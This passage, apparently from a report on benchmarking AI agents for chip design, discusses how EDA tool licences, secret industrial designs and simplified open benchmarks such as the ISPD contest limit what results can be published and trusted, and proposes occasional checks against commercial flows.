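Licences may also restrict what a group can publish, and Google's blind study of 20 TPU blocks is the clearest example in this field. Such comparisons aren't always prohibited, since Cheng and colleagues in San Diego published results for three named versions of Cadence's tool. The terms depend on the vendor and the contract, so a team should get written agreement on what it may publish before it runs the experiment.

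A benchmark can partly avoid this problem by grading every agent's design with the same commercial tool, so that the published scores compare the designs rather than the tool and its competitors. CktEvo did something similar when it ran original and edited code through Design Compiler. Vendors may accept this more readily, but publishing the scores still requires permission if the licence covers any published measurement.

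Industrial designs are usually secret too. Open designs can substitute for them, but they may be in a model's training data and seldom have the size or tight targets of a commercial product. There are plenty to choose from, as Qian and colleagues searched about 51,000 public repositories for DVBench. Companies could also run a published protocol on their own designs and release only success rates and ratios. Outsiders would have to trust the company to follow the protocol, so a visit from an independent auditor would make the figures much more convincing.

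The ISPD contest avoids licences and secrecy by using open designs, OpenROAD and ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre factory process. Anyone can rerun it, but it is simpler than a real project. It checks timing at only one combination of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, whereas a commercial chip has to work across many. It assumes that the clock signal reaches every register at the same instant. It also checks only for signals that arrive too late, although one that arrives too early can make a register store the wrong value. For 2027, Kahng and colleagues are considering checking more combinations and checking for early signals. They would account for uneven clock arrival by letting programs work after the clock network has been built.

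An open benchmark can still be useful to industry if someone occasionally checks it against a commercial flow. Organisers could run the ten best entries through commercial tools with a realistic process, under a suitable licence, and publish only whether the order changed. If the order stayed much the same, other teams could keep using the open benchmark with more confidence. If it changed, the open scores would still be reproducible but would be a poor guide to which agent a chip company should choose.
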